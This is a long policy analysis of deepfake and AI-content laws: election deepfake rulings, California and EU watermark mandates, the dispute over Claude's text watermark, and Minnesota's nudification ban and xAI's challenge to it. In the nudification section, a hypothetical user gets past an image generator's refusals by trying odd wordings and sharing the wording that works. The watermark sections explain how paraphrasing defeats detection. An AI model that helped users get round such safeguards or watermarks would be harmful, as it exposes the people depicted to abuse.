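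SB 25's definition caused the viewpoint problem. The law covers AI content that depicts a candidate or party "with the intent to injure the reputation" of either or to "otherwise deceive a voter", according to MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026). An attack is therefore much more likely than praise to require a label.

Watters's ruling matters outside Montana because most states with election deepfake laws also rely on disclosure. It shows that a label and an exemption for satire are not enough to save such a law, but not that every disclosure law will fail. A state could remove the viewpoint objection by requiring the same label on every realistic AI depiction of a candidate, flattering or not, though the rule would still be content-based and compel speech.

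The order is also preliminary, and Watters, citing *Trump v. CASA*, limited it to Bartel and his committee. The commissioner and the attorney general cannot act against Bartel's or the committee's advertisements (Lutey, 2026, *Federal court blocks Montana's AI campaign ad law*). Any other group that sent the same mailers before the November election could still have faced a complaint.

### Minnesota's law is still in force

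Minnesota's 2023 law bans deepfakes meant to influence an election and is closer to AB 2839 than to Montana's law. In 2024, Kohls and Mary Franson, a Republican state representative, asked a federal court to block it.

On 9 February 2026 the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against them without finding the law constitutional. It held that Franson had waited too long, because she asked for an emergency order 16 months after the law passed, which undercut her claim of urgency, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026). The trial judge had also ruled that Kohls could not sue, because his videos carried parody labels and so did not risk breaking the law. In California, Kohls had sued on the day the governor signed the bill, and his labels had not prevented him from suing.

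| Law | What it restricts | Ruling | Whom the order protects |
|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 2655 | Platforms that leave up reported deepfakes | Section 230 overrides it (August 2025) | X and Rumble, plus all other online services by agreement |
| California AB 2839 | Deepfakes likely to harm candidates or trust in results | Unconstitutional (August 2025) | Kohls, The Babylon Bee and Rickert |
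| Hawaii Act 191 | Reckless distribution of unlabelled deceptive advertisements | Unconstitutional (January 2026) | Apparently everyone |
| Montana SB 25 | Unlabelled deepfakes meant to injure a candidate or deceive voters | Probably unconstitutional (September 2026) | Bartel and his committee |
| Minnesota's 2023 law | Deepfakes meant to influence an election | No emergency order (February 2026) | Nobody |

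Minnesota can therefore still enforce its law, but no court appears to have upheld an election deepfake law against a First Amendment challenge on the merits. The three judges who reached the question all ruled for the challengers.

That record is limited evidence because all three judges sit in the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, and so applied the same appeals court's precedents. The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Reply Brief in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) also used the Hawaii ruling to argue that Bartel had the right to sue.

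The challengers were also unusually sympathetic, being satirists and a committee that had put cartoonish props in politicians' hands. No state has yet defended one of these laws against someone like Dana, who made a convincing fake of a crime and wanted voters to believe it. She would still benefit if a court struck down the whole law, but a judge who had to rule on her clip might look harder for a way to save part of the law.

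### Vermont's S.23

In January 2026, a Vermont Senate committee was working on S.23, a bill on synthetic media in elections. Its papers for 16 January include the full AB 2839 judgment, so the committee had access to Mendez's criticisms and his list of narrower laws while it could still change the bill.

The copy does not prove that the judgment changed the bill. Proof would require an amendment that followed one of the judge's suggestions, or a legislator who cited the case as a reason for an amendment. The committee was also free to disagree with the judge, because Vermont is in a different federal circuit and a California trial judge's ruling does not bind Vermont's courts.

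## Watermark duties for AI companies

Most election deepfake laws regulate the people who post deepfakes, while Yvette Clarke's 2019 bill put its main duty on the people who make them. In 2024, two California legislators sought instead to regulate the companies that build the tools. These companies are easier to find than anonymous posters and have weaker First Amendment objections to disclosure rules.

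### Two California bills of 2024

Assembly member Buffy Wicks introduced AB 3211 in February 2024. It would have required AI companies to put "imperceptible and maximally indelible watermarks" in everything their systems made, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *California Provenance, Authenticity and Watermarking Standards* (2024). The bill also covered businesses that don't generate content. It would have required large platforms to label synthetic content and makers of recording devices to let users attach provenance data to genuine recordings, according to LegiPlex's *California Assembly Bill AB3211*.

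The bill would have applied to systems already in use. According to a California State Assembly analysis, a company would have had to stop supporting an older system unless it released a tool that recognised the system's output or published research showing that nobody could reasonably mistake that output for the real thing. An early draft let the state's Department of Technology fine a violator up to $1 million or 5% of its annual global revenue, whichever was greater.

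Senator Josh Becker's SB 942 required much less. It covered only companies whose generative AI systems had more than a million monthly visitors or users. Those companies had to put a hidden mark in images, video and audio, offer users an optional visible label, and provide a free tool for checking whether a file came from their own system. An early draft also required the tool to work on text, but the final bill dropped that requirement. The penalty was $5,000 per violation, and each day counted as a separate violation. Only the attorney general, city attorneys and county counsel could sue.

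Governor Newsom signed SB 942 on 19 September 2024. AB 3211 had already failed on 31 August, the last day of the session, when the Senate moved it to the inactive file at the request of Senator Lena Gonzalez.

AB 3211 was broader than the bill that passed, and its breadth probably hurt it indirectly, because a bill that regulates cameras, search engines and AI models needs a lot of rewriting. The Assembly had passed it by 62 votes to 0. A software trade group that had called it unworkable in the spring softened its criticism after amendments, and OpenAI, Microsoft and Adobe supported it by late August. But the last text, the California Legislature's *California Digital Content Provenance Standards* (2024), shows Senate amendments on 22 and 23 August, which left about a week for the Senate to vote and for the Assembly to approve the changes.

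### What California requires now

Wicks got much of what she wanted a year later. Her bill AB 853, signed in October 2025, added platforms and camera makers to Becker's law but gave them more time to comply. It also postponed the law's original duties from January to August 2026.

From 1 January 2027, large platforms must check files for standard provenance data, tell users when it is available, and not knowingly remove it. Websites that offer AI models for download may not knowingly include any that don't add the required marks. From 2028, makers of new cameras, phones and voice recorders must let users record where a file came from.

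The law took effect on 2 August 2026, and SB 1000, signed on 30 September, rewrote it with immediate effect. The table compares the failed bill with the law before and after the rewrite.

| | AB 3211 (died 2024) | SB 942 as signed (2024) | The law in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies covered | All sizes | Over 1 million monthly users | All sizes, if the system is open to Californians |
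| Hidden mark | Required | Required | Required |
| Visible label | Large platforms add it | AI companies offer it as an option | Not required of AI companies |
| Text | Included in an Assembly version | Excluded | Excluded |
| Large platforms | Covered | Not covered | Covered from January 2027 |
| Camera makers | Covered | Not covered | Covered from January 2028 |

Removing the user threshold was the biggest change. A student who puts a small image generator online now has the same basic duties as Google. SB 1000 eases the burden by letting providers send users to a suitable third-party checking tool, as Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) explains. But the penalty doesn't vary with the provider's size. If each day counts as one violation, ignoring the law for a year would cost about $1.8 million, which would ruin the student but be trivial for Google.

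Dropping the visible label is harder to justify. According to the bill's findings, in the text published by CalMatters (2026), "conflicting" visible and hidden information damages trust. Such a conflict could arise if someone put a visible AI label on a genuine photograph. But SB 942 had only required companies to offer the label, and honest users might have wanted it. Until the platform duties begin in January, California's law doesn't require anyone to show viewers anything.

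SB 1000 also exempts, until 2029, tools designed mainly to assist people with disabilities. Companies that falsely claim the exemption face a $50,000 penalty. The Texas election bills that FIRE criticised had no similar exemption to protect uses such as Jennifer Wexton's artificial voice.

### The federal bills

Congress has considered similar duties without enacting them. Senators Brian Schatz, a Democrat, and John Kennedy, a Republican, introduced the AI Labeling Act in 2023. It would have required AI companies to put a clear visible disclosure and identifying metadata on generated images, video and audio. The Federal Trade Commission would have enforced the rule. The bill went further than SB 942 by making the visible disclosure compulsory.

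Senators Maria Cantwell, Marsha Blackburn and Martin Heinrich introduced the COPIED Act (Content Origin Protection and Integrity from Edited and Deepfaked Media Act) in July 2024. It would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology to develop standards, and require makers of AI tools to let users attach provenance data. It would also ban people from tampering with that data, and ban companies from training AI on marked work without the owner's consent. Federal officials, state officials and the owners of the work could enforce it.

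That last ban made the COPIED Act partly a bill about copyright and AI training, which the music industry and AI companies were already fighting over. The sponsors reintroduced the act in 2025. Neither bill has become law.

### Two ways to mark a file

The leading standard for provenance data comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies. When a company's software makes an image, the company writes a short note saying so, adds a code computed from the image, and signs both with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature. If someone has altered the image or the note, the code or signature will no longer match.

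C2PA's weakness is that it stores the record alongside the picture. As TechInformed points out, C2PA makes changes to the record detectable but can't prevent its removal. Removal is often accidental, since a screenshot or a routine format conversion produces a new file without the record.

To add a watermark, the generator changes many of the picture's pixels by amounts too small to see. The changes follow a pattern that depends on a secret key, and a detector with the key looks for that pattern. Because the pattern runs through the whole image, it can survive compression or cropping that would remove the metadata. But a watermark holds much less information than signed metadata, and only someone with the right detector can find it. The two work best together, because a surviving watermark can point to a copy of the lost metadata stored elsewhere.

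California's statute requires a mark that is "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", as far as technically feasible, but doesn't name a technology. Metadata alone probably falls short for pictures, since image watermarks exist. In August 2026, according to Search Engine Journal, OpenAI listed both C2PA metadata and SynthID, Google's watermark, for images. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes only signed metadata for its image files. Anthropic could argue that a watermark isn't feasible for a simple chart, but that argument would be weaker for a detailed picture.

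Suppose Dana had used a large company's video generator to fake her mayor taking a bribe. The company would have to mark the clip with its name, the system and version, the date and time, a unique identifier, and whether the system had created or altered the clip. The mayor's staff could upload the clip to the company's tool and, if the mark had survived, have good evidence within minutes that it was fake. That would be far quicker than a defamation suit and would help with the last-minute fakes that were hard to stop under the election laws.

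The staff might have to try several tools, because each company's tool only has to recognise output from that company's own systems. The result would not name Dana, because a tool is generally not allowed to reveal personal information. If she had instead slowed down a real recording with ordinary editing software, as someone did with a video of Nancy Pelosi in 2019, the recording would carry no mark.

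### Marking text

A text watermark has to depend on the choice of words, because text has no pixels to adjust. Adobe traces one of the basic methods to a 2023 paper by John Kirchenbauer and colleagues. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before each token, the software uses a secret key and the preceding text to sort the vocabulary into a favoured list and a disfavoured one. It then makes the model more likely to choose from the favoured list. The lists change at every step, so a reader won't notice the model favouring particular words.

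Someone with the key can rebuild the lists and count how often the writer picked from the favoured one. The test is

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

where T is the number of tokens, g is the number from the favoured list, and γ is the share that would come from that list by chance. The top of the fraction is the surplus of favoured tokens. The bottom is the typical size of a chance fluctuation.

If γ = 0.5, an unmarked text of 200 tokens would have an average of 100 favoured tokens by chance, with a standard deviation of about 7.1. A text with 130 favoured tokens has a surplus of 30, so z is about 4.2. Roughly one in 75,000 unmarked texts of that length would have 130 or more.

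If a passage has 20 tokens and 13 are favoured, the proportion is the same 65%, but the surplus is only 3. A typical fluctuation is about 2.2, so z is about 1.3. More than one in eight unmarked texts of this length would have at least 13 favoured tokens by chance. A detector that flagged passages on this evidence would often flag the work of people who had never used AI.

Even a strict cut-off produces some false alarms at large scale. If a website ran the 200-token test on 10 million human-written posts, it could expect to wrongly flag about 130. This estimate assumes that each token is an independent choice, which is only roughly true. A post full of repeated phrases can score high or low by chance.

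Factual passages and computer code also leave less room for a watermark, because a model can describe the weather in many ways but can correctly finish "2 + 2 =" in only one. Editing weakens the watermark too. *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models*, a follow-up study by Kirchenbauer and colleagues, found that after people heavily paraphrased marked text, a detector set to allow one false alarm in 100,000 needed about 800 tokens on average to find the watermark. A detector might still identify a long essay after that much paraphrasing but would not identify a social media post.

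### What a missing mark means

Watermarks can perform much better in laboratory tests than in ordinary use, where a file passes through several people and websites before a user sees it. In October 2025 The Washington Post uploaded an AI-made video with C2PA data to eight social platforms. Only YouTube gave viewers any sign that it was artificial, and that sign was hidden in the description. The same month Indicator, a publication about online deception, reported that large platforms had labelled only about 30% of the 516 AI-made posts it had put on them.

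These tests measured labels, so they can't be used to work out exactly how many marks survived, because a platform can receive an intact mark and ignore it. The viewer sees no label whether the mark was lost or ignored. California's 2027 duties on platforms address this gap more directly than its duties on AI companies do.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 online images are AI-made, companies mark 160 of them, and half of those marks survive sharing. Then 80 images have a detectable mark and 920 don't. Of those 920, 120 are AI-made and 800 are genuine photographs, so an image without a detectable mark has about a 13% chance of being AI-made.

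You started with a 20% chance, so finding no mark should reassure you only a little. Even if every mark survived, the chance would still be nearly 5%, because some toolmakers hadn't marked their images. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why better watermarks from the big companies have a limited effect, since the people most determined to deceive can choose a tool that doesn't comply.

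A mark is good evidence that a company's AI handled the file, but the content may still be genuine. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* says that a file can carry a mark because someone used Claude to convert it. California's new requirement to disclose whether a system created or altered the content helps, but "altered" covers anything from tidying the background of a video to making it falsely show someone taking a bribe.

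### Whether labels change what people believe

A mark matters to the public only if a platform turns it into a label, and experiments on labels have had mixed results.

For a 2024 study, Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi showed news headlines to nearly 5,000 people in the United States and Britain. Labeling a headline "AI-generated" made people rate it as less accurate and less willing to share it, even when the headline was true or a person had written it. Labeling a headline false had about three times the effect. Participants seemed to assume that "AI-generated" meant a machine had done everything without supervision.

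Labeling may work differently for persuasive messages. Isabel Gallegos and colleagues gave about 1,600 Americans an AI-written argument about a public policy. They told some participants that AI had written it, told others that a human expert had, and told the rest nothing. The arguments shifted opinions by nearly 10 percentage points on average. Almost everyone who saw a label believed it, but the labels made no significant difference to how far opinions shifted. This makes sense because an argument can be good whoever wrote it, whereas a fake recording's force depends on people believing the event happened.

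Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky showed people deepfake videos of someone confessing to a crime or other wrongdoing. Despite a warning that the video was fake, many viewers still used the confession to judge the person's guilt, including some who believed the warning. This supports Danielle Citron's objection to labelling defamatory deepfakes. A label on Dana's clip would probably help the mayor, but it would not undo all the harm.

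The experiments also suggest why companies might prefer hidden marks to visible ones. *The Watermarking Era* (Uuk, 2026) cites Walter Pasquarelli of the University of Cambridge, who points to evidence that engagement falls sharply once people know AI made something. A platform that earns money from engagement therefore has a reason to make its labels small.

### Article 50 of the EU's AI Act

The European Union has gone further than California. Article 50 of its AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI systems to put machine-readable marks on the audio, images, video and text those systems produce. The marks must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as technically feasible. Those who use AI professionally must separately disclose deepfakes, with lighter rules for art and satire. They must also disclose AI-written text on matters of public interest, unless a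 human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. Priya, the comedian who used a senator's cloned voice, would normally fall outside the deepfake duty if she wasn't acting professionally, whereas Clarke's bill didn't distinguish between professional and non-professional use.

The duties began on 2 August 2026, the same day as California's. Companies had until 2 December to start marking the output of systems already on the market. A company that does not comply can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). For a large company, that is a much more serious threat than California's penalty of $5,000 a day.

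The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* gives the details. It usually calls for at least two layers of marking, such as metadata and a watermark. Plain text needs only one layer because it cannot carry metadata, and text under 200 tokens needs no watermark, as Freshfields explains. That exemption is sensible given the arithmetic above. By 18 November, 266 organisations had signed one or both parts of the code, including Google, OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and Anthropic.

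Not every company that signed the code immediately marked all its output. In August, Google was marking text from its Gemini app, while OpenAI did not yet list text among its marked formats. The research may also lag behind the law. *Watermarking Large Language Models in Europe* (2025) compared the available methods with the act's four standards and found that none met them all. Regulators will therefore have to decide how much imperfection the words "as far as is technically feasible" excuse.

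In the California State Senate's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026), the chairs of the group that drafted the code's marking rules called them "aligned" with California's. That is fair for pictures and sound, but the two laws differ completely on text, and text caused the trouble.

### The dispute over Claude's watermark

In August 2026 Anthropic announced that new Claude models would watermark their text. It said it would apply the watermark worldwide because it had no durable way to limit it by region. Californians would therefore get marked text from Claude even though their legislature had left text out. Monash Lens' *It's not cheating, it's quiet efficiency* reports that many users complained online and cancelled their subscriptions.

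The technology writer John Gruber made the best-known case against it in *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing* (2026). He argued that no two synonyms mean exactly the same thing, so a model that picks words to leave a trace must sometimes pass over the best one. He accepted that a model has to trade quality against speed and cost, because he benefits from all three, but he objected to giving up any clarity to leave hidden clues about where a text came from. He also complained that Anthropic had first promised an "imperceptible" mark without saying how it worked.

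Gruber described the method that uses lists of favoured and disfavoured words, which changes the odds of each word. Anthropic uses a different method, a version of Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text. A language model already uses a random number to make many close choices, such as between "overcast" and "grey". Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that the watermark replaces that random number with one computed from a secret key and the preceding words. Both words stay about as likely as before, and Claude will not choose a word it wouldn't otherwise have considered.

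This answers most of Gruber's objection. Even without a watermark, he would have been given a random pick from the plausible words, rather than the single best one. The evidence on quality also favours Anthropic. According to CEPA, a policy institute, Google tested its version on almost 20 million Gemini responses, and users rated marked and unmarked answers equally well. But thumbs-up ratings might miss a difference that a careful stylist would notice.

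Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the code, told Euractiv that watermarking lowers quality only in very short texts, which is why the code exempts them. She concedes slightly more than Anthropic, which claims that the watermark has no effect on quality. A Commission spokesperson also denied that the rules make AI writing worse.

Gruber's complaint about the announcement was fair, because Anthropic didn't publish its explanation until at least three days later, on 14 August, and critics had to guess in the meantime.

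A more serious worry is how people will use a positive result. The watermark can show that Claude was probably involved, but not whether it wrote the text or heavily edited it. Anthropic says that light proofreading may leave too few of Claude's words to detect the watermark. A translation, however, carries the full watermark, even if a person wrote the whole original. CEPA points out that this matters for the many people who work in English as an additional language and use AI to improve their writing.

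In 2023 Weixin Liang and colleagues found that seven detectors, which guessed from writing style alone, wrongly flagged an average of 61% of essays by non-native English speakers as AI-written. A watermark test should not make that mistake, because it checks word choices against a key and ignores how simple the prose is. But a university that treats any trace of Claude as cheating could still punish a student who wrote her own essay and had Claude translate it. She could not run the test herself to prepare a defence, because Anthropic has so far opened its text detector only to organisations such as regulators, newsrooms, researchers and educational institutions.

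## Minnesota's ban on tools that make fake nude images

In 2026 Minnesota banned tools that make realistic nude images of real people. The law applies to whoever offers the tool, while most other laws on fake sexual images apply to the people who make or share the images or to the sites that host them. It also goes further than watermark laws, which let an AI company's tool make almost any image as long as the image carries a mark.

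### From SF 1119 to HF 1606

Senator Erin Maye Quade introduced the first version of the bill in February 2025. The Minnesota Senate's *S.F. No. 1119* (2025) defined "nudify" as either altering an image to reveal an intimate part that the original didn't show, or producing a depiction so realistic that a reasonable person would believe it revealed an identifiable person's intimate part. Meeting the first definition was enough, so a program that undressed a cartoon character would have broken the law.

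Legislators added the proposal to a larger package that year but did not enact it, according to Fox 9's *Nudification deepfake tech could be banned in MN under new proposed bill*. It is hard to tell whether the proposal's wording contributed to its failure.

Representative Jessica Hanson's House bill, HF 1606, was introduced the same month, and Minnesota bills remain active for two years. A summary by the Minnesota House Research Department shows that an early version kept the Senate bill's minimum penalty of $500,000. The version amended by a committee in March, the Minnesota House of Representatives' *H. F. No. 1606* (2026), added a ban on advertising and an exemption for tools that require skill. The table compares the 2025 bill with the final law, the Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606*.

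| | SF 1119 (2025, not enacted) | HF 1606 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as nudifying | Revealing an intimate part, or a realistic depiction of an identifiable person's | Both: a new intimate part, and realistic enough to seem to belong to an identifiable person |
| List of intimate parts | From the state's civil law on sexual deepfakes | From its criminal law on sexual assault |
| Who can sue | Anyone injured | The person depicted |
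| State penalty | At least $500,000 per use | Up to $500,000 per use |
| Advertising such tools | Not covered | Banned |
| Exemption | None | Tools that require a user's technical or artistic skill |

Most of the changes made the law narrower or more flexible. For a tool that made 100 nudified images, the 2025 bill would have required a penalty of at least $50 million, whereas under HF 1606 a court could impose no more than that amount.

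The list of intimate parts is an exception. A sexual assault law has a long list because it deals with unwanted touching. The list includes the inner thigh, as Jeff Kosseff, a First Amendment scholar at the University of Minnesota, pointed out in MPR News' *First Amendment questions at center of lawsuit against Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026). Including the inner thigh makes sense for touching, but when applied to images, the list covers many ordinary beach photographs.

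### The Grok scandal

In early 2026 people used a new image-editing feature of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to sexualise photographs of others on X. That March RAINN, a group that campaigns against sexual violence, told Minnesota legislators that the tool had made an estimated 3 million photorealistic sexualised images in 11 days, or 190 a minute. About 23,000 of them appeared to show children.

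The bill was already about a year old when the scandal broke, and its supporters had started with a different problem. In February 2026, three women told a House committee that a man they had trusted had used the technology on them and dozens of others, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026). One of them, Jessica Guistolise, said he had taken a family photo from her private Facebook account. Another, Megan Hurley, missed two months of work.

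Grok made the bill more urgent and showed that a general-purpose product could do what specialist "nudify" apps did. The House passed HF 1606 on 23 April, the Senate passed it on 29 April, and Governor Tim Walz signed it on 7 May. In all, 197 legislators voted for it and one against, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026).

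### Three tools under the law

HF 1606 forbids anyone who owns or controls a website, app or other service from letting a user nudify an image with it or nudifying one for the user. The text does not mention what the company knew, what precautions it took or whether the person depicted consented. The person depicted can claim up to three times their actual losses, plus punitive damages and legal costs. The attorney general can seek a separate penalty of up to $500,000 per use, which goes to services for crime victims.

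Suppose Mei's colleague made his fake picture of her with a nudify app that advertises with the slogan "Undress Any Girl You Want". RAINN told legislators that this slogan was in real use. The app's owner has broken the law twice, by letting him use the app and by advertising it. Mei can sue the owner even if she never learns who uploaded her photograph. This helps because, according to RAINN, more than half of victims don't know who targeted them. If the owner is abroad, though, she may struggle to collect any money.

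**A general image model.** Suppose the colleague instead used a mainstream image generator trained to refuse such requests, and tried odd wordings until one worked. The maker is liable for that image, however good its safeguards were. If Minnesotans edit 10 million pictures a year with the tool and one edit in a million gets past the safeguards, the maker faces up to $5 million in penalties.

The maker could argue that it did not "allow" something it had tried to prevent. That is a reasonable reading of "allow", but the word doesn't appear in the clause about nudifying an image on a user's behalf. The maker could also claim the exemption for tools that require skill, since only a skilled user could get past the safeguards. That argument would fail once the colleague posted his wording for others to copy.

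Nadia has had a mastectomy, and her surgeon uses an AI program to show her how a reconstructed breast might look. The program adds a breast that the original photograph doesn't show. Because Nadia recognises herself, she is identifiable under the law even if the picture leaves out her face. The program's owner has therefore broken the law, although Nadia asked for the picture.

The exemption would apply only if the program required "substantial" skill from its user, and a one-click simulator doesn't. A gifted painter who uses a simple tool is not exempt either, because the test is how much skill the tool requires, not how much the user has.

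The state answers that people can make the same pictures in other ways. An artist can use Photoshop, and an adult who wants a nude photograph of herself can take one. These alternatives work for most consenting adults but not for Nadia, who can't photograph a breast she doesn't have yet.

### xAI's lawsuit

xAI sued Attorney General Keith Ellison on 27 July 2026, five days before the law took effect, and asked for an emergency order two days later. Judge Donovan Frank refused on 31 July. He wrote in *Order* (Frank, 2026) that waiting nearly three months after the governor signed the law suggested that the harm was not immediate.

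On 4 September Frank also refused to block the law for the rest of the case. He found that xAI had not shown irreparable harm and that the public interest strongly favoured the state. He did not decide the First Amendment question (MLex, *xAI loses bid to block Minnesota's AI nudification law*, 2026). The US Justice Department had sided with xAI, according to Raw Story's *Elon Musk suffers setback in crusade to take on law* (2026). *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok* (Ticong, 2026) reported that xAI had changed Grok in Minnesota by then.

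xAI appealed, and on 2 October the Eighth Circuit paused enforcement while it considers the case. Its order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026). In February the same court had refused to block Minnesota's election deepfake law because Mary Franson had waited 16 months to ask. xAI's much shorter delay may explain the different result. The judges may also have thought that xAI was likely to win, but an unexplained order is weak evidence of that.

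The order may not protect other companies, because xAI asked Frank to stop the state from enforcing the law against xAI itself. It probably doesn't stop someone like Mei from suing a nudify app in a Minnesota court either, because the attorney general is the only defendant. No further ruling appears to have followed by early December.

### The bookseller who had not read the book

Critics of the law rely on *Smith v. California*, a 1959 Supreme Court case. A Los Angeles ordinance made it a crime for a bookseller to have an obscene book in his shop, even if he didn't know what was in it. Obscenity had no constitutional protection, but the Court struck the ordinance down because booksellers would stock only the books they had inspected, and customers would lose access to lawful books too.

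An AI company can similarly argue that if every failure of its safeguards could cost $500,000, its safest course is to refuse any request that involves skin, or to stop offering image editing in Minnesota. Kosseff told MPR News that xAI was making roughly this argument, saying it has no business case for offering the tool there.

The bookseller in *Smith* faced a criminal conviction, while HF 1606 is a civil law. This difference probably helps Minnesota less than it seems to, because in 1964 the Supreme Court used the reasoning in *Smith* to limit civil damages for libel. A more useful difference for the state is that the bookseller only sold what others had written, whereas Grok makes the picture. xAI can test and change its own product, and it has told the court that it can switch off the relevant feature separately. But testing can't guarantee that a general image model will never fail.

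Another argument for strict liability is that a victim may find it expensive or impossible to prove what a company knew, because the evidence is mostly in the company's own files. Product liability law often spares injured customers that burden for the same reason.

### Product or speech

The state says *Smith* is irrelevant because HF 1606 regulates a product, not speech. On this view, xAI has no free-speech claim of its own because its users decide what pictures to make. The state cites court rulings on computer code for 3D-printed guns and on software that breaks copy protection. One of those rulings compared selling such software to selling lock picks for breaking into bookshops, which is not the same as reading the books.

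Unlike a lock pick, however, an image generator produces pictures. HF 1606 also defines the banned feature by what the picture shows, so the law is hard to apply without looking at the picture. A court could still agree with the state that the law's purpose is to prevent harm rather than suppress an idea, and apply intermediate scrutiny. Kosseff thinks companies have First Amendment rights in expressive technology and users have rights to create and receive images. He expects the courts to take years to decide whose rights count.

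The state can more easily show that the harm is serious, and xAI does not dispute the state's interest in preventing it. Ellison's lawyers argue that the injury happens when the tool makes the image, before anyone posts it. Laws on sharing and removal come too late to prevent that injury, and a victim has to find the image before she can use them. Kosseff thinks Minnesota has a stronger case than California had for its election law, because political speech gets more protection than fake intimate images.

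But the state's brief wrongly cites the Minnesota Supreme Court's ruling on real intimate images as showing that the First Amendment doesn't protect them. The court applied strict scrutiny to the law on such images and upheld it partly because of its consent and mental-state requirements, which HF 1606 lacks.

### Swimwear and sumo wrestlers

xAI also argues that the law is overbroad. One of its examples is an AI image of two well-known politicians, JB Pritzker and Chris Christie, as sumo wrestlers, according to Gizmodo. Reason's *Minnesota’s nudification ban could punish people over parodies and stripped-down selfies* (2026) adds people who edit pictures of themselves. Even a writer with no sympathy for Musk can agree with some of this: Techdirt's *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit* (2026) calls the law "very badly drafted".

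The state replies that the law "fully exempts parody and satire" because it covers only images realistic enough to be believed. The text doesn't quite support this. The test is whether a reasonable person would believe that the body part belongs to the politician, and a viewer could recognize the sumo wrestling image as a joke but still assume that the bare chest was his. The state also concedes that the law applies when a tool alters a photograph of a fully clothed man to show him in a Speedo.

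Under *Moody v. NetChoice*, though, a law is overbroad only if its unconstitutional applications are substantial compared with its legitimate ones. xAI has told the court that in 2026 it suspended 50,000 accounts and sent 70,000 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. Some of those reports may concern images of invented children, which HF 1606 doesn't cover. But xAI gave no comparable figure for lawful images that the ban would stop, so the state can fairly argue that a few odd examples are not enough.

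Section 230 is less likely to decide the case, because a court may well find that Grok helped create the image rather than just hosting what a user had posted. An app store that offered another company's nudify app would have a better claim to protection. HF 1606 includes a clause stating that it leaves Section 230 unchanged, but the clause has no effect because a state law cannot change a federal one.

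### What the company would have to know

The Supreme Court decided in *Smith* that the bookseller had to have some guilty state of mind, but did not say which. Kosseff (2026) writes in *Musk’s Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI’s First Amendment* that the Eighth Circuit's review may settle what AI companies must know before a state can hold them liable.

Under a recklessness standard, a company would be liable if it knew of a serious risk that people would nudify images with its tool and ignored that risk. The owner of Mei's colleague's app would still be liable. The maker of the general image model would not be liable for one picture if it had tested its safeguards and fixed the gaps it found, but it would be if it had received thousands of complaints and left the feature running. xAI's figures on suspended accounts could help both sides, since they show that the company knew of a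 large problem and was acting on it.

The effect of a knowledge standard would depend on what the company had to know. If it had to know about each image, even the nudify app's maker could escape liability, because the software handles uploads without an employee looking at them. A drafter could avoid this by requiring only that the company know what people mainly use the tool for. The app's maker would then be liable, while the general image model's maker normally would not be, even if it had been careless. Tennessee's ELVIS Act has a similar test based on a tool's primary purpose.

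Neither standard would help Nadia's surgeon if it applied only to making the image, because the simulator's owner knows what the program produces. The law would need an exception for consent, or a rule that the owner is liable only if it knew that the person depicted had not consented or recklessly ignored that fact. Kosseff considers the lack of a consent requirement probably the most important weakness in HF 1606, because most laws on intimate images include one.

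Adding a recklessness requirement would not excuse the operators of nudify apps. RAINN told legislators that, in one study, fewer than half of the apps asked whether the person in the picture had consented. An operator whose app does ask could still be reckless if it only requires users to tick a box.

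## What separated the bills that passed and lasted from those that did not

Minnesota's nudification ban requires no guilty state of mind and has no exception for consent, yet only one legislator voted against it. Sasse's 2018 bill was drafted more carefully, requiring specific intent, but died in committee. This contrast suggests that careful drafting is not what gets bills through a legislature.

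The table lists the eight cases, with separate rows for failed and enacted versions where both exist. The third column covers only harm that someone has to prove, so it leaves out harm the defendant merely intended.

| Bill or law | Trigger | Harm to prove | Mental state | Who bears the duty | Who can enforce | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S. 3805 (2018) | Making or sharing a realistic fake | None | Intent to facilitate a crime or tort | Makers, sharers | Federal prosecutors | Stalled |
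| Clarke's labelling bills (2019–2023) | Unlabelled realistic fake made without consent | A tendency to harm, loosely defined | Intent to post it online, or knowledge that someone would | Makers, software companies, later platforms | Government, person depicted | Stalled |
| New York A.8155-B (2018) | Unauthorized replica in a performance | None | Intent to suggest the real person is performing | Users of the replica | Person depicted, heirs | Stalled |
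| New York replica law (2020) | Unauthorized replica of a dead performer | Public likely to think the heirs agreed | None in most cases | Users of the replica | Heirs | In force |
| NO FAKES Act (2026 text) | Unauthorized replica | None | Knowledge, or formal notice for upload sites | Posters, platforms, toolmakers | Person depicted, heirs | Stalled so far |
| California AB 602 (2019) | Fake sexual image shared without consent | None | Makers should have known there was no consent, sharers knew | Makers, sharers | Person depicted | In force |
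| TAKE IT DOWN Act, crime against adults (2025) | Realistic intimate forgery published without consent | Actual harm, unless the defendant intended it | Knowing publication | Publishers | Federal prosecutors | In use |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act, removal duty (2025) | A victim's request | None | None | Platforms | Federal Trade Commission | In force, no known lawsuit |
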